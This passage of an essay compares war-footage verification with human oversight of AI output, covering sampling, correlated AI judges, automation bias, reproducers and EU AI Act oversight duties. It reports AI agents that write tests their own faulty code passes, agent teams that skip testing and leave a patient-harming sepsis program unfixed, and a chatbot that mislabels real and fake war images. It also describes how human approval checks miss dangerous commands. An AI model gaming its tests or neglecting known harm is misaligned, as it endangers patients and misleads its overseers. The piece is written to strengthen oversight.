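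A crowd is also hard to direct in an emergency. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out that a platform can move its own moderators to deal with a surge, but can't do the same with volunteers. Meta nonetheless replaced its American fact-checking programme with crowd notes in 2025. Its Oversight Board has warned that expanding them outside the United States could harm people living under repression or in conflict, for whom writing any note may be dangerous.

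### Letting software search first

Software can search far more material than people can, and people can then check what it finds. In late 2023, for example, the *New York Times* investigated whether Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in southern Gaza, where it had told civilians to go for safety. No official count existed. Such bombs leave distinctive craters in sandy ground, so the team trained an AI tool to look for them in satellite images.

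The tool marked more than 1,600 possible craters. Journalists checked every one and threw out shadows, water towers and craters from an earlier conflict. They then measured the rest and kept those about 40 feet (12 metres) or more across, a size that experts said usually only a 2,000-pound bomb produces. Seward, who leads the newspaper's AI work, said in *AI news that's fit to print*, a few months after the investigation, that the final count was 208, from satellite images and drone footage. In 2026, Malachy Browne instead recalled more than 500 large craters and 1,600 others. He may have been thinking of *‘Not seen since Vietnam’*, a separate analysis for CNN in which Qiblawi, Goodwin and colleagues reported more than 500 craters of that size in Gaza.

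A journalist examined every candidate the tool marked, so the fact that only about 13% ended up in the final count did not make the investigation unreliable. Nobody checked the places the tool had left unmarked, so the review could not catch craters the tool had missed, and the count of 208 is a minimum. That was enough for the newspaper's purpose, which was to show that the bombs had endangered civilians throughout the area, but not to show that a particular district had escaped them.

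A team can estimate how much its software misses by checking a random sample of the areas the software didn't mark. Suppose the images cover 10,000 squares of land and the software marks 1,600, leaving 8,400. Reviewers examine 420 of those, or 5%, and find two large craters. Multiplying by 20 suggests that the software missed about 40 large craters. Because this estimate is based on only two craters, the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to about 145. A larger sample would narrow the range.

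The crater search also had advantages that a flooded desk lacks. The images came from satellites, so forgers hadn't filled them with false craters. A tool that searched social media for missile strikes would send reviewers more generated strikes as well as more real ones. Craters also have a simple, regular shape. Browne told the Reuters Institute that AI has more trouble finding complex objects with inconsistent features, though the *Times* has used it to trace a Chinese surveillance balloon across the Pacific. AI is also good for finding the moments in a week of CCTV footage when something moves. According to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*, the newspaper's AI team helps reporters search hundreds of hours of video.

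Full Fact (2026) says its AI tools allow small teams "to work at internet scale". That is realistic for finding and matching claims, but someone still has to check the results. During the Iran war, many X users skipped that step and asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether a video was real. BBC Verify found that Grok had several times wrongly identified AI-generated footage of Tel Aviv as authentic. For hours, Grok's replies also misidentified a genuine picture of the destroyed school in Minab as an old one from Kabul, and labelled the news reports a hoax. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE then had to debunk the chatbot's claims as well as the original rumour.

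### Money and the limits of watching

Many desks have less money to deal with a growing amount of material. Browne expects shrinking newsroom resources to be a major problem, especially outside the largest organisations. Full Fact reports that fact-checkers face political, legal and economic pressure while platforms are cutting back their own moderation.

The work has become more expensive. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at *The Guardian*, told Columbia Journalism Review that she started with a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, but now needs very costly software. Hadi Al Khatib, who founded Syrian Archive, said that identifying new weapons requires specialists. Large newsrooms can buy the sharpest satellite pictures, which many non-profits can't afford. Emily Tripp of Airwars sees this as a loss for a field that was supposed to be open to anyone.

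More money could pay for more people, but each of them can safely watch only a limited amount of violence. Andy Carvin, a pioneer of open-source reporting, wrote in 2019 about being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Browne told the Reuters Institute that graphic material does the most harm when it comes on top of other pressures at work or at home. A backlog that never shrinks is likely to be one of those pressures. Managers at the *Times* track who has been watching what and try to share out the worst footage, and staff can get counselling. Freelancers may not be able to afford to turn the work down.

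Bellingcat trains its investigators and offers them regular sessions with psychologists. Waters suggests watching in black and white, turning off the sound, skimming with the scroll bar or covering part of the screen with a piece of paper. These habits help, but they can get in the way of a check, so someone eventually has to watch the clip without them. Investigators in Minneapolis had to listen closely to the gunshots to line up their videos, and the detail that identifies a place may be right beside a body.

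Waters also wants people to feel able to say, "Actually, I can't do this today." A desk can allow this only if it has planned for it. Suppose four of the 12 people look at graphic footage on any given day, and can check 16 such clips a day between them. If 15 arrive a day, a clip that has to wait will wait a full working day on average, even if the other eight people have nothing to do.

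## What footage verification implies for people who oversee AI output

Some software maintainers are now as overloaded as any verification desk. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars and televisions. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that in May 2026 his team was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. One Thursday, 18 arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that would have been two months' worth, he notes in his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026.

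Almost all the vulnerability reports sent to curl now involve AI. Many of those sent in 2025 were junk, and in early 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had gone by April, and that 15% to 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, about the same share as before AI. But better reports take longer to deal with. A maintainer can reject an absurd report in a minute. For a good one, Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public warning.

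The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. They feared being overwhelmed when they reopened, but received only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026. Even so, Stenberg reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the October release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one the project rated high severity.

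Anyone who relies on AI for code, research or advice can run into the same problem as footage investigators. The output is easy to produce but slow to check, and polish no longer shows that anyone took care. A long, detailed bug report used to be some evidence that someone had worked hard on it, much as a minaret in a video that matched one at a real location used to be evidence that someone had filmed there.

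Experience with verifying footage suggests four rules for people who oversee AI output. They should judge output by evidence the AI didn't write, and count reviewers as independent only if they don't share a source or a model. When they can't read everything, they should choose a sample deliberately and measure what it misses. They should also record where output came from as soon as the AI produces it.

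### Tests, logs and sources

For AI output, the nearest equivalents of an independently ordered satellite image are test results, machine logs and original documents. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, reports that its code passed every test, the log from the computer that ran the tests is better evidence than the report, provided the agent couldn't edit the log. The tests may share the code's faults, because an agent that misunderstands what a program should do can write the wrong program and then write tests that the wrong program passes.

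For a software bug, the most useful trace is a reproducer, a set of steps or a short program that triggers the fault. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* reports that the Linux project wants concise reports with a verified reproducer. Maintainers can run the reproducer without judging how convincing the report sounds.

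A reproducer doesn't prove that a reported vulnerability is real. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email, with reproducers. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

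So 41 of the 45 reports identified something real, but only five counted as vulnerabilities. That count partly reflects curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. Running a reproducer can show that a fault exists, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could use it. Similarly, confirming where a video was filmed doesn't show that its caption is true.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

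Companies often ask several AI models to judge a piece of output and then go with the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much independent evidence such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

The calculation uses the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together:

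effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similarly correlated judges can't raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

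Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern when models chose the better of two responses. Its ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Choosing better models from different companies didn't solve the problem. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Agreement adds little evidence when it has a common cause, as it does with three clips from one forger.

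Shared mistakes can also spread into new systems. Developers train other models on AI judges' preferences, so if every judge favours the same kind of wrong answer, a new model may learn to produce it. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which can reveal mistakes that comparing the judges with each other would miss.

Kernel maintainers have noticed a similar effect among people who use AI to look for bugs. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says reports to the Linux security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most are now correct, but duplicates arrive daily. greg k-h (2026), another kernel maintainer, describes different groups reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Two such reports aren't independent investigations if both people asked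 similar models similar questions. They do show that an attacker could easily find the bug, so *security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells reporters to treat anything they found with AI as already public.

### When people defer to the machine

A human reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming their own isn't fully independent either. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

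The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

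Those gaps overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures. A comparison with people working unaided is fairer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

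Asking the AI to explain itself may not reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. An organisation could do this for a sample of cases, since doing it for all of them would lose most of the time the AI saves.

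### AI teams that check less

AI agents can also leave the checking to each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and cost.

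With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Together, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The newsrooms that published SalamPix's photos made a similar mistake, because each company relied on another to examine them.

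Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a single safety lead, an agent who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. This supports putting one named person or agent in charge of checking the finished product.

The evidence is less clear outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for just one of the five models. All five were Claude models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also labelled the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. It had to support each label with a quotation, but it may still share some of the agents' blind spots.

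### How much a sample can find

An organisation whose AI system produces 100,000 outputs a month can't read them all, but it can learn a lot from a few hundred. Suppose 1% are bad and a reviewer reads 100 chosen at random. The chance that all 100 are good is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of finding at least one bad output is 63%. If the reviewer reads 300, that chance rises to 95%. A reviewer who reads 300 and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that less than about 1% are bad. A random sample of 300 would support the same conclusion about ten million outputs.

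This assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad output on reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on this. Claude Code writes software and, in manual mode, asks the user's permission before running commands. In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, the researchers replaced one routine request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

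Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with automated checks, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. But the fall from 17% to 5% is what you would expect if people stop reading after dozens of harmless requests.

If reviewers of the random sample caught bad outputs at the same 13.6% rate, they would have only about a one in three chance of noticing any after reading 300 outputs. They would need to read about 2,200 for a 95% chance. Organisations can measure their own reviewers' catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a known fault in a way that can't cause harm. Without that figure, a clean sample may mean only that tired reviewers missed the bad outputs.

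Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare faults, however attentive the reviewer is. If one output in 10,000 would delete a customer's records, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 30,000. For a fault this serious, it is better to check the outputs most likely to contain it.

Suppose ten of the month's 100,000 outputs would cause severe damage, and eight of those ten are among the 2,000 outputs that delete data, move money or change who has access to a system. If reviewers read 2,000 outputs at random, they have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If they read the 2,000 risky outputs instead, they will read all eight. They should still sample the remaining outputs at random, as the *New York Times* could have done with the land its crater search left unmarked, because otherwise they have no chance of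 finding the other two.

Asking fewer questions may also help people pay attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. The rejections show that users don't approve everything automatically. They don't show that users are good at spotting danger, because users may reject a plan when they just want something else.

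Reviewing code takes more than approving or rejecting it. Some of the fixes in Anthropic's November email to curl were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to analyse the long report and write their own fix.

Measured error rates are scarce, even where people know they need them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 mentioned hallucination, or AI inventing false information, as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated, and it found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. The review sensibly recommends using AI to collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verifying it.

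### Keeping a record from the start

Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI to write a report. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. Labels on AI video have the same weakness when they depend on the uploader's honesty.

A record is more dependable if software makes it automatically when the output is created. For a research summary, it could include the exact question, the model's version, the documents it retrieved and the name of whoever approved the result. Nobody can properly repeat the check without the original question because, as WITNESS staff explain in the Reuters Institute article, a chatbot's answer can change with how and when someone asks.

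Programmers already do much of this. Version-control software records each change to a program with its date and author, so a maintainer who confirms a flaw can usually find out when it appeared and which releases contain it. This record, like the hash of an archived video, shows where something came from but not whether it is correct.

### What overseers can do that verifiers can't

A news desk has to work with whatever a stranger filmed, but people who run an AI system can set its task, limit what it may do, save its logs and run it again. They can also ask for a one-page report instead of twenty pages, or require a reproducer. Curl's maintainers could close their inbox for a month, which a verification desk can hardly do during a war.

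Running a system several times can reveal errors. If it gives five different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least four are wrong. But matching answers don't show that the answer is right, because the system may have made the same mistake each time. Changing the model, the source documents or the method is a better test.

Some output can also be checked exactly and with little effort. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Reading it at a line a second, six hours a day, would take more than two years. Lean's community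 certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People have to check that the formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which is much less work than reading 17 million lines. Nobody had to judge whether the proof looked careful or trust the AI that helped write it.

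Most work has no check this good. The table compares some of the outputs discussed in this section.

| AI output | Cheapest good check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the statement means what they think it means |
| Bug report | Run the reproducer | Whether the bug is dangerous |
| Program that sorts patients | Test it on patients whose diagnosis is known | Whether future patients will be similar |
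| Business advice | None | Almost everything |

Srinivasan and colleagues could score the sepsis programs in their study against 100 patient records with known outcomes. But the consulting proposals they asked agents to write had no answer key, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the proposals for ethics and business value. Overseers of such output depend on judgement and outside evidence nearly as much as a journalist with one anonymous clip does.

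### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Most everyday chatbot answers and AI-written code fall outside this category.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article names automation bias as something they should remain aware of. Other articles require the systems to keep automatic logs, and organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

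These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

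*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three kinds of overseers, who approve each decision, step in only for exceptions, or set goals and review overall performance. Anthropic's testers were approving each decision when 86% of them let a dangerous command through, even though this kind of oversight sounds the safest. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch, so a company could appoint trained people and give them a stop button without knowing whether they notice any errors.

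The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule is sensible, but both people start from the match the system suggested, so they may well both confirm a stranger who closely resembles the suspect.
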